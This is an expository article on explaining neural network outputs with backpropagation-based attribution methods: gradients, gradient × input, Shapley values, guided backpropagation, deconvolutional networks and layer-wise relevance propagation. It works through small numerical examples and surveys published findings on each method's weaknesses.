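# Layer-wise relevance propagation and related backpropagation rules for attributing a neural network's output to its inputs

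## How a backward pass can assign importance to inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from the output, such as the score an image classifier gives the class "boat", and works backward one layer at a time, dividing the score among the neurons that produced it until every pixel has a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015. Guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and PatternAttribution use the same kind of backward pass with different arithmetic, and researchers have since adapted the idea to transformers.

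Attributions are mainly used to check what a network's predictions depend on. A network that reads medical images, for example, may reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts unrelated to the disease. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argue in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) that explaining the network's predictions can expose such a strategy before it causes harm in use.

Whichever rule it uses, the backward pass produces an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. For images, people usually display the scores as a heatmap. But "contributed" has more than one reasonable meaning, even in a network with only two inputs.

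### The forward pass

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron j takes the activations a_i of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, adds up the products together with a constant b_j (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function g:

z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j,  a_j = g(z_j)

The product z_ij = a_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and most rules for sending importance backward divide it according to these contributions. The activation function g is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero.

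Image networks rely on convolution, a kind of weighted sum. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Each output therefore depends on only a few neighbouring inputs, and every position shares the same weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) give an example in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, where a 3 × 3 kernel fits onto a 4 × 4 image in four positions. Unrolling the image into a list of 16 numbers turns the convolution into multiplication by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row holds the nine kernel weights and seven zeros. Any rule that works for weighted sums therefore works for convolutions too.

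Pooling layers shrink the grid by summarising each small patch as one number. Average pooling is also a weighted sum, with equal weights. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the patch and has no weights, so the designer of a backward rule has to decide separately how to handle it.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually start from the logit. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise a class score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used the logit because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, gives another reason, which is that an input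 can contribute more to the logit yet get less credit for the final output. For example, an output that squashes the logit x1 + x2 into the range 0 to 1 equals 0.5 when both inputs are zero. At (50, 0), the output is almost 1, and x1 gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is still almost 1, but the two inputs split the rise, so x1 gets only 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

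### Ordinary backpropagation and what the methods change

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule. It starts with the value 1 at the output and applies one local step per layer, working back to the inputs.

- At a weighted sum, neuron i gets the total, over all the neurons j that it feeds, of the derivative at z_j times the weight w_ij. If the forward step is y = Wx, the backward step is multiplication by W transposed, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the same step for convolutions.
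- At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if z_j was positive in the forward pass, and becomes zero otherwise.
- At max pooling, the position that held the largest value gets everything and the rest of the patch gets nothing.
- At average pooling, every position in the patch gets an equal part.

One backward pass gives the derivative of the network's output with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of this derivative to make what they called saliency maps.

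The gradient can also be calculated as a sum over paths, a view that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of the weights and activation derivatives along it. The methods covered here keep this calculation but replace some of its local steps. Some change the factor at the ReLU, and others change how a weighted sum divides the quantity that reaches it. That quantity is then no longer a derivative. It is usually called relevance, and a propagation rule is the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.

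### From sensitivity to shares of the output

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which differs from how much each input contributes to the output, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast of capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05a + 10b. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into b. But an investor who put $100,000 into a and $1,000 into b will end up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from a. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes the same point about a car detector, whose gradient explains what would make the image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

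The simplest repair is gradient × input, which multiplies each input by its derivative:

R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

For the investments this gives $105,000 and $10,000, as it should. In a network of ReLUs without biases the scores also add up exactly to the output, because scaling such a network's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. (The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation turns out to give the same scores in ReLU networks, up to details of numerical stability.)

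Many of the methods are designed so that the input scores add up to the output, a property called conservation. Let R_j be the relevance of neuron j, and R_i←j the share of it that goes to neuron i. Conservation requires that the shares leaving j add up to R_j, and that R_i be the sum of all the shares arriving at i. The total is then the same at every layer, so the input scores sum to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into each junction must flow out again. Conservation fixes the total relevance but does not determine how it is divided among the neurons.

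Measuring each input's share of the output also requires a zero point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For a network, a neutral input such as an all-black image, called the reference input or baseline, represents the absence of the cause. The sum to conserve is then f(x) minus the output at the reference. As references, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image for handwritten digits, whose background is zero, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA.

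Gradient × input also has a reference, which is implicitly zero. As a result, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, if black has the value 0, the heatmap for a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

### Two inputs, three answers

Consider the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

at the input x = (2, 1). It is a close variant of a network that Shrikumar and colleagues use, and for non-negative inputs it computes the smaller of the two. One hidden neuron has the value ReLU(2) = 2, the other ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

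Both ReLUs receive positive sums, so derivatives pass through them unchanged. Two paths lead from x1 to the output, and their weight products, 1 and −1, cancel. Only one path leads from x2 to the output, with weights −1 and −1, whose product is 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 1), and gradient × input is (0 × 2, 1 × 1) = (0, 1).

Next, we remove the inputs one at a time. Setting x1 to zero gives f(0, 1) = 0, and setting x2 to zero gives f(2, 0) = 2 − 2 = 0. Each removal lowers the output by 1, so the effects are (1, 1).

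A compromise comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost or gain among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how it carries over to networks. Begin at the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one by one, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output at the moment of its switch, averaged over all orders. With n features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values, the formula is

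φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Its standing rests on a short list of fairness axioms. With two inputs and a zero reference there are only two orders to check. If x1 comes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when x2 joins. If x2 comes first, the output stays at 0 and rises when x1 joins. Each input gets the full 1 in one order and nothing in the other, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

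| Procedure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of setting each input to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, zero reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. A score of 0 for x1 reflects that lowering x1 from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the output, since x2 is still the smaller input, while a score of 1 reflects that removing x1 altogether reduces the output to 0. The whole output here is an interaction effect, meaning it appears only when both inputs are present, and the procedures differ in how they divide it between the inputs. No pair of scores can match the effect of every removal, because matching each single removal requires scores of (1, 1), while matching the removal of both inputs requires scores that sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that none of the methods they studied can match the effect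 of removing each possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that zeroing, gradient × input and DeepLIFT agree for a linear model with a zero reference, where they all give the exact Shapley values.

For the minimum of two inputs, Shrikumar and colleagues considered it misleading to give all the importance to one input, because that hides the fact that both matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan were less sure. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, and it also gives all the importance to the smaller input. They compared this with the Shapley answer and called the preference "somewhat subjective", which seems right as long as nobody has said what the scores are for.

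Zeroing takes one forward pass per feature, and the Shapley value takes far more computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and even a single order takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one gradient, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

If the gradient is so cheap, a changed backward pass needs some justification. Critics had three complaints.

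Gradients can assign zero importance to inputs that matter when the output has saturated. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), the output rises from 0 to 1 as i1 + i2 increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, but at (1, 1) both the gradient and gradient × input are (0, 0). Zeroing one input at a time also gives each input zero importance, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). When both inputs are necessary, zeroing them one at a time instead counts their joint effect twice.

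Gradient × input scores can also jump at a ReLU's threshold. Let y = ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, gradient × input gives x a score of 0. Just above, at x = 10 + ε, it gives x a score of 10 + ε and the bias a score of −10, although the output has risen only from 0 to ε. Shrikumar and colleagues saw what looks like the same problem in a network trained on simulated DNA. The scores for a protein's binding pattern jumped once the match reached a certain strength and hardly distinguished between stronger matches, so weak matches could get too much credit. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients, which avoids both saturation and threshold jumps, did about as well as gradient × input, so they concluded that both problems are probably uncommon on that data. How much these problems matter therefore depends on the network and the task.

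The third complaint is that gradients are noisy, especially in deep networks. Gradient heatmaps of photographs tend to show scattered bright pixels with no visible relation to the object. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely even though the predicted class stayed the same. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that the gradients of a plain 50-layer network are indistinguishable from white noise. Residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, keep some correlation between gradients at nearby points. When Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did.

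As a remedy, Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over about 50 copies of the image with random noise added. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they were compared by eye because there was no ground truth. A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful, since the network may really use the scattered pixels. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a classifier's outputs to pixels in its training images, still applied SmoothGrad to its maps and left open whether the noise reflects features of the model or a limitation of the method.

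## Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation are the two earliest methods that replace a step of backpropagation, and both replace only the ReLU step. Their pictures are much cleaner than gradient heatmaps, but later research found that most of the detail comes from the input image and has little to do with the class being explained.

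### Running a classifier in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had set off a given neuron inside a classifier. They run the image forward, keep that neuron's activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and work back down to the pixels. Each layer of the classifier convolves, applies a ReLU and sometimes pools, so the deconvolutional network reverses these operations in the opposite order:

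- It unpools, putting each value back at the position where the forward pass found the maximum.
- It rectifies, setting negative values to zero.
- It filters, convolving with the same kernels flipped vertically and horizontally.

The pictures helped them improve a well-known classifier. Its second layer showed aliasing, which they traced to first-layer kernels that moved across the image four pixels at a time. Using smaller kernels and smaller steps removed the aliasing and raised the accuracy. The pictures also showed that one group of neurons was responding to grass in the background, which explained why the images that activated the group most strongly seemed to have nothing in common.

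Max pooling has no exact inverse because it discards all but one value in each patch. Zeiler and Fergus therefore use "switches" to record the position of each maximum during the forward pass, and their method sends the signal back to those positions. Ordinary backpropagation does the same at max pooling layers.

Below the chosen neuron, the switches are the only information about the particular image that the deconvolutional network uses. Without them, the backward pass from a given neuron would produce the same picture for every image, up to scale. In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), reconstructions from a network with max pooling contained many of the image's edges, while reconstructions with average pooling, which has no maxima and so no switches to record, had no discernible structure.

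The filtering step is also ordinary backpropagation, because convolving with the flipped kernels is the same as multiplying by the transpose of the convolution's matrix. The kernels are flipped because the step goes from outputs back to inputs. If a kernel's top-left weight links an output to the pixel above and to the left of it, then the output is below and to the right of that pixel. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) explains that this step doesn't require a record of the forward pass, because the layer is linear and its derivative is therefore the same for every input. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two methods layer by layer and showed that the deconvolutional network differs from the gradient only at the ReLU.

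### Three steps at the ReLU

Let z be the sum that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass. When both are negative, all three methods pass on nothing. The other cases are:

| Method | Condition for passing R on | z > 0, R > 0 | z > 0, R < 0 | z < 0, R > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | R | R | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | R | 0 | R |
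| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | R | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus justified applying a ReLU to the backward signal by pointing out that ReLU activations are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. This makes sense if the backward signal is a reconstructed activation, but less sense if it is a derivative, because the derivative with respect to a positive activation can be negative.

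Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* to visualise an image classifier that had no max pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvolutional network still gave recognisable patterns for the first three layers but failed for higher ones. They attributed this failure to higher neurons responding to many different patterns, so that no single picture can represent such a neuron unless a specific image guides the reconstruction. Guided backpropagation uses the image by blocking the signal wherever z was negative, so the record of which ReLUs were active replaces the switches. It also keeps the deconvolutional network's block on negative signals, because a negative signal marks a neuron that lowers the activation being visualised. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

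To compare the methods, they inserted max pooling into the trained network so that it had switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvolutional network failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a second network, which had been trained with max pooling. They judged all the pictures by eye.

### The two-input example

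In the network f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at x = (2, 1), the output sends a signal of 1 to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. The gradient method keeps both signals, so it assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2.

The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation both set the negative entry of (1, −1) to 0, giving (1, 0). Then x1 receives 1 and x2, which feeds only the second unit, receives 0, which is the reverse of the gradient's result.

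The zero for x2 is hard to defend, because x2 is the smaller input and raising it raises the output. Raising x2 shrinks the second hidden unit, which lowers the output, but both methods stop the signal at that unit, so none reaches x2. They therefore discard some evidence for the output along with the evidence against it. The saturation example from Shrikumar and colleagues, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), is a more extreme case. Increasing either input can only raise y or leave it unchanged, yet both methods score both inputs zero everywhere, even below saturation, where the gradient is (1, 1).

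Inputs that lower the output can disappear in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) in their counterexamples. With x1 = 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is never positive, so x2 gets a score of zero for every input. Negative scores can still appear at the pixels, because the last filtering step has no ReLU after it. Even so, neither method reliably finds evidence against a class.

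Conservation also fails. At (2, 1) the scores (1, 0) happen to add up to the output, but doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to 2 and leaves the scores at (1, 0). Multiplying the scores by the inputs doesn't restore conservation, since at (2, 1) it gives (2, 0), whose sum is twice the output.

The two methods differ when a forward sum is negative. At x = (−1, 1), both hidden units are off and the output is 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation give (0, 0), but the deconvolutional network still gives (1, 0) because it does not use the forward sums.

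### Why the pictures resemble the input

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether such pictures describe the neuron they start from. They kept the switches and the record of active ReLUs from one image and changed only the starting point of the backward pass. They started from the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely changed, particularly for deep layers. This was true of the gradient, the deconvolutional network and a hybrid that amounts to guided backpropagation. The pictures therefore depended mainly on what the forward pass recorded. Edges appeared only when the backward pass included its own ReLU.

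Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. They begin with a network that has learned nothing, since all its weights are random. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. If y_j is the j-th patch of the image, w_i the i-th filter, and V_ij the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen logit, then

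f = Σ_i Σ_j V_ij ReLU(w_i · y_j)

where every entry of w and V is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. Guided backpropagation then proceeds as follows.

1. The signal reaching the hidden unit for filter i at patch j is V_ij. It survives only if V_ij is positive and the filter fired there, meaning w_i · y_j > 0.
2. Each surviving unit adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by V_ij, to the picture at the location of patch j.
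3. With many filters, the sum at each location is close to N times its average. Since V and w are independent, this average is a product of two averages. The first, over the positive part of V_ij, is a positive constant. The second, over the filters that fired (counting the others as zero), is c/√(2π) × y_j/‖y_j‖, which points in the direction of the patch itself. A filter fires when it leans towards the patch, and its components in all other directions cancel out.
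4. Every location therefore shows its own patch, and the overlapping patches add up to approximately the original image. The weights V contribute only a constant, so the picture is the same for every class.

Both blocks at the ReLU are necessary for this. The gradient lets negative V_ij through, so the first average is zero and only noise remains. The deconvolutional network lets through filters that did not fire, so the second average is zero and again only noise remains.

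Max pooling makes the deconvolutional network's picture usable. The largest value in a patch is usually positive, so the switches mostly select positions where the filter fired, and this replaces the missing forward block. The replacement is imperfect because a filter may fire at several positions in one pooling window and only one gets through. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the pictures' odd texture.

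Local connections matter because the number of filters needed in step 3 grows with the size of the patch. For a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, which has 27 values, their bound requires at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer treats the whole image as one patch, which has 150,528 values for a 224 × 224 colour image. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, a fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

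The proof also assumes that all patches have the same norm, and it leaves out the image's borders. In photographs the norms differ, and the formula then rescales each patch to the same norm, so faint texture comes out as strongly as sharp contrast. The result is still a version of the image and independent of the class. Nie and colleagues argue that in deeper random networks, the signals reaching the first layer remain approximately independent with mean zero if the layers are wide.

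The assumption of random weights does not hold after training. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and drop out of the picture, and later layers remove more patches. On this account, the picture is a filtered copy of the image. The argument that the picture also stays the same for every class is weaker. It relies on different neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 having nearly identical weight histograms, but two neurons can have the same histogram and still give their large weights to quite different inputs. The evidence for trained networks is mainly experimental.

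### The experiments on random and trained networks

Nie and colleagues ran the three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a network with random weights and 256 filters. Only guided backpropagation showed the cat. When they added max pooling, the deconvolutional network showed it too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise.

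Nie and colleagues then took 10,000 ImageNet images and compared the pictures each method produced for two randomly chosen classes. In the trained VGG-16, the gradient's pictures differed far more between classes than those of the other two methods. This seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in the gradient's pictures as well. Part of the explanation may be that they compared pictures by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured distances between pixel values, and two noisy pictures can look alike while differing at almost every pixel.

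In another test, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the trained network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient visualization changed considerably, but the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation visualizations stayed almost the same despite the new classification.

Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once the convolutional layers had trained weights, training the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the visualization, even though the classification depends on them.

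A picture that doesn't distinguish between classes can still help find the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the pictures to separate foreground from background in 4,276 images and measured the overlap with the correct outlines. With AlexNet, a standard image classifier, the average overlap was 57% for the gradient, 56% for the hybrid method, 48% for the deconvolutional network and 46% for a fixed blob used in place of the picture. The hybrid method's pictures had sharper edges than the gradient's, but this didn't improve the overlap.

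### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still cover both methods, but not favorably. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list both as failing conservation and the randomization test, and say they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) also ran the randomization test in *When Explanations Lie* and found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same after they randomized the last layer.

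Guided backpropagation is still used in medical research. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings to measure how relevant each part of the signal is to a chosen class score. The image-recovery problem could arise there too, because Nie and colleagues' proof doesn't require a two-dimensional input. A simple precaution is to compute the map for a second class. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain why the network chose one diagnosis over the other.

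## The basic relevance propagation rule through convolution, pooling and ReLU

Layer-wise relevance propagation requires its scores to add up to the network's output, which the scores from guided backpropagation don't do. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined the method by this constraint, called conservation, rather than by a formula.

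Many divisions of relevance satisfy conservation, but some are misleading. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation alone is not enough. For a single weighted sum, the natural scores are the contributions themselves, here 3 and −1.

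In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance usually differs from its sum, so the basic rule uses the contributions as proportions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i' z_i'j) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution a_i w_ij, and the sum in the denominator runs over all neurons i' that feed j. In the example, the proportions are 3/2 and −1/2. If the neuron's relevance were 10 rather than 2, its inputs would get 15 and −5. Other papers call this rule LRP-0 or the z-rule.

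### Convolution in four steps

A program can apply the rule to a whole layer with four simple operations. Montavon and colleagues give these operations for a variant that keeps only the positive weights, and the basic rule uses the same steps with all the weights. As an example, we use the input (1, 2, 1) and the kernel (1, 2), with no bias, and assume that the relevance arriving at each of the two outputs equals that output's value.

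1. Run the layer forward. The outputs are z = (1×1 + 2×2, 1×2 + 2×1) = (5, 4).
2. Divide the relevance at each output by the output's value: s = (5/5, 4/4) = (1, 1).
3. Apply the transposed convolution, which sends each entry of s back through the kernel's weights: c = (1×1, 2×1 + 1×1, 2×1) = (1, 3, 2).
4. Multiply by the input: R = (1×1, 2×3, 1×2) = (1, 6, 2).

The input scores sum to 9, the same total as the relevance at the outputs. The middle input gets the most because it has the largest value and feeds both outputs. If the relevance at the outputs were (10, 4) instead, step 2 would give (2, 1) and the input scores would be (2, 10, 2), so both totals would be 14.

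Step 3 is the backward step of ordinary backpropagation for a convolution, so deep learning libraries already have fast code for it. Only the division in step 2 and the multiplication in step 4 are new.

### ReLUs and biases

A ReLU has one input and one output, so conservation requires the relevance of the activation a_j to pass unchanged to the sum z_j. Ordinary backpropagation has to block the gradient at a ReLU whose sum was negative. The basic rule needs no such step because an inactive neuron has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it.

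Bach and colleagues point out that once R_j is known, the way it divides among the inputs doesn't depend on the activation function g. The function matters only through a_j, which determines how much relevance neuron j receives from above. The rule therefore works even where g has no derivative. They considered the rule sensible for functions that never decrease and equal zero at zero, such as ReLU and tanh.

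Biases make conservation less tidy. Bach and colleagues put the whole sum z_j, including the bias b_j, in the denominator. The inputs of neuron j then receive a total of

R_j × (1 − b_j / z_j)

and the bias absorbs the rest. Give the convolution above a bias of −1, so that its outputs fall to (4, 3), and let the relevance again equal the outputs. The input scores are still (1, 6, 2). They sum to 9 although the outputs sum to 7, because each output's bias accounts for −1. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and with that input included the total is conserved.

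Another option is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the real inputs share all the relevance. The scores become (0.8, 4.7, 1.5), which sum to 7. Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing the bias's part over the inputs afterwards. Papers and software differ in which option they use. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for attribution methods, includes the bias in the denominator. The choice affects both the rule's relation to the gradient and its numerical stability.

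### The ε rule

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the proportions z_ij / z_j can become very large. Bach and colleagues' first remedy was to push the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) × R_j

where sign(z_j) is −1 for negative sums and +1 otherwise. (Their second remedy, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately.) In a neuron without a bias, the shares now add up to

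R_j × |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε)

so some relevance leaks away at every layer. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose sum is 10 loses about 1% of its relevance, while a neuron whose sum is 0.1 loses half. As ε becomes very large, almost nothing reaches the input.

Because the loss of relevance depends on the size of the sum, ε changes the pattern of a heatmap as well as its total. Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The heatmaps were coarser and had less negative relevance with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.01. They suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons with small sums, where contributions of opposite signs nearly cancel, and that ε suppresses these neurons most. They checked this explanation on only a few images and didn't claim that it always holds.

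### Pooling

The basic rule applies directly to average pooling, which is a weighted sum. Suppose an average pooling layer follows the convolution with outputs (5, 4). The two positions contribute 2.5 and 2 to the pooled output of 4.5, so the rule splits a relevance of 4.5 into 2.5 and 2. The position with the larger activation gets more relevance, even though the derivative is the same at both positions.

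Max pooling needs a separate rule. Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest activation in the patch, a choice known as winner-take-all. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations instead. If a max pooling layer follows the convolution, its output is max(5, 4) = 5. For a relevance of 5, winner-take-all sends back 5 and 0, while the proportional rule sends back about 2.78 and 2.22.

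| Rule at max pooling | Relevance of the convolution's outputs | Scores of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | (5, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Proportional | (25/9, 20/9) | (5/9, 30/9, 10/9) | 5 |

Montavon and colleagues prefer the proportional rule because it makes the explanation continuous, so nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores. Raising the third input from 1 to 1.5 makes the convolution's outputs equal at 5. As the third input crosses 1.5, the winner-take-all scores jump from about (1, 4, 0) to about (0, 2, 3), even though the output hardly changes. The proportional rule gives about (0.5, 3, 1.5) on both sides of 1.5.

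But the smoother proportional rule can assign relevance to an input whose removal doesn't change the maximum. At the original input (1, 2, 1), setting the third input to zero lowers the second convolution output from 4 to 2 and leaves the maximum at 5. The proportional rule still gives that input a score of 10/9, while winner-take-all gives it zero.

### Normalization layers

Some early image networks also contain local renormalization layers, which divide each activation x_k by a quantity that grows with the activity around it:

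y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

where b and c are constants and the sum includes neuron k itself. This doesn't have the form of a weighted sum followed by an activation function, so the basic rule doesn't cover it. Bach and colleagues ignored these layers and passed the relevance of y_k straight to x_k.

Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, worked out a rule that takes the neighbours into account. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. Comparing the actual input with one in which only neuron k is active, they obtained

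y_k ≈ x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c − 2bc Σ_{j≠k} x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

The first term belongs to neuron k, and each term in the sum belongs to one neighbour j. With b = c = 1 and two neurons whose activations are 2 and 1, the first neuron's normalized value is 2/6, or about 0.33. Its own term is 0.40 and its neighbour's is −0.11. These add up to 0.29 rather than 0.33 because the expansion is approximate. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives proportions of about 1.38 and −0.38. The neighbour's share is negative because its activity suppresses the first neuron.

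Binder and colleagues compared this treatment with ignoring the layer by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recording how the class score fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the heatmap ranks important pixels earlier. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the Taylor treatment reduced the area from 37.1 to 35.5 with the ε rule at ε = 0.01. On ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, it clearly helped at ε = 0.01 and ε = 1, but at ε = 100 it did slightly worse than ignoring the layer.

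In the same experiments, ε = 1 gave better heatmaps than 0.01 or 100 on both ImageNet and MIT Places, so a moderate ε did more than prevent division by zero. Later image networks mostly use batch normalization instead of local renormalization, and it can be merged into a neighbouring convolution before a propagation rule is applied.

### The same scores as gradient × input

The basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a network of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, provided that the denominator includes the bias and max pooling uses winner-take-all. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) and *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved this separately.

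Let δ_j = ∂f/∂a_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron j. The proof works backward from the output to show that R_j = a_j δ_j for every neuron in every layer.

1. At the output, the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for the neurons j of one layer, and consider a neuron i that feeds them. If z_j is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so a_j = z_j. The share that i receives from j is (z_ij / z_j) × a_j δ_j. The z_j and a_j cancel, leaving z_ij δ_j = a_i w_ij δ_j.
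3. If z_j is negative or zero, then a_j = 0. Neuron j has no relevance to pass on, and backpropagation passes nothing through its ReLU either.
4. Adding up the shares gives R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij δ_j, where the sum covers the active neurons. By the chain rule, this sum is ∂f/∂a_i, so the claim holds for neuron i.
5. At max pooling, the winner's activation equals the pooled value and its derivative is the pooled value's derivative, so it gets exactly the relevance that winner-take-all gives it. All other positions get zero from both methods.

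Repeating these steps down to the input gives R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. In the convolution example, the gradient of max(x1 + 2x2, x2 + 2x3) at (1, 2, 1) is (1, 2, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives (1, 4, 0), which matches the winner-take-all scores.

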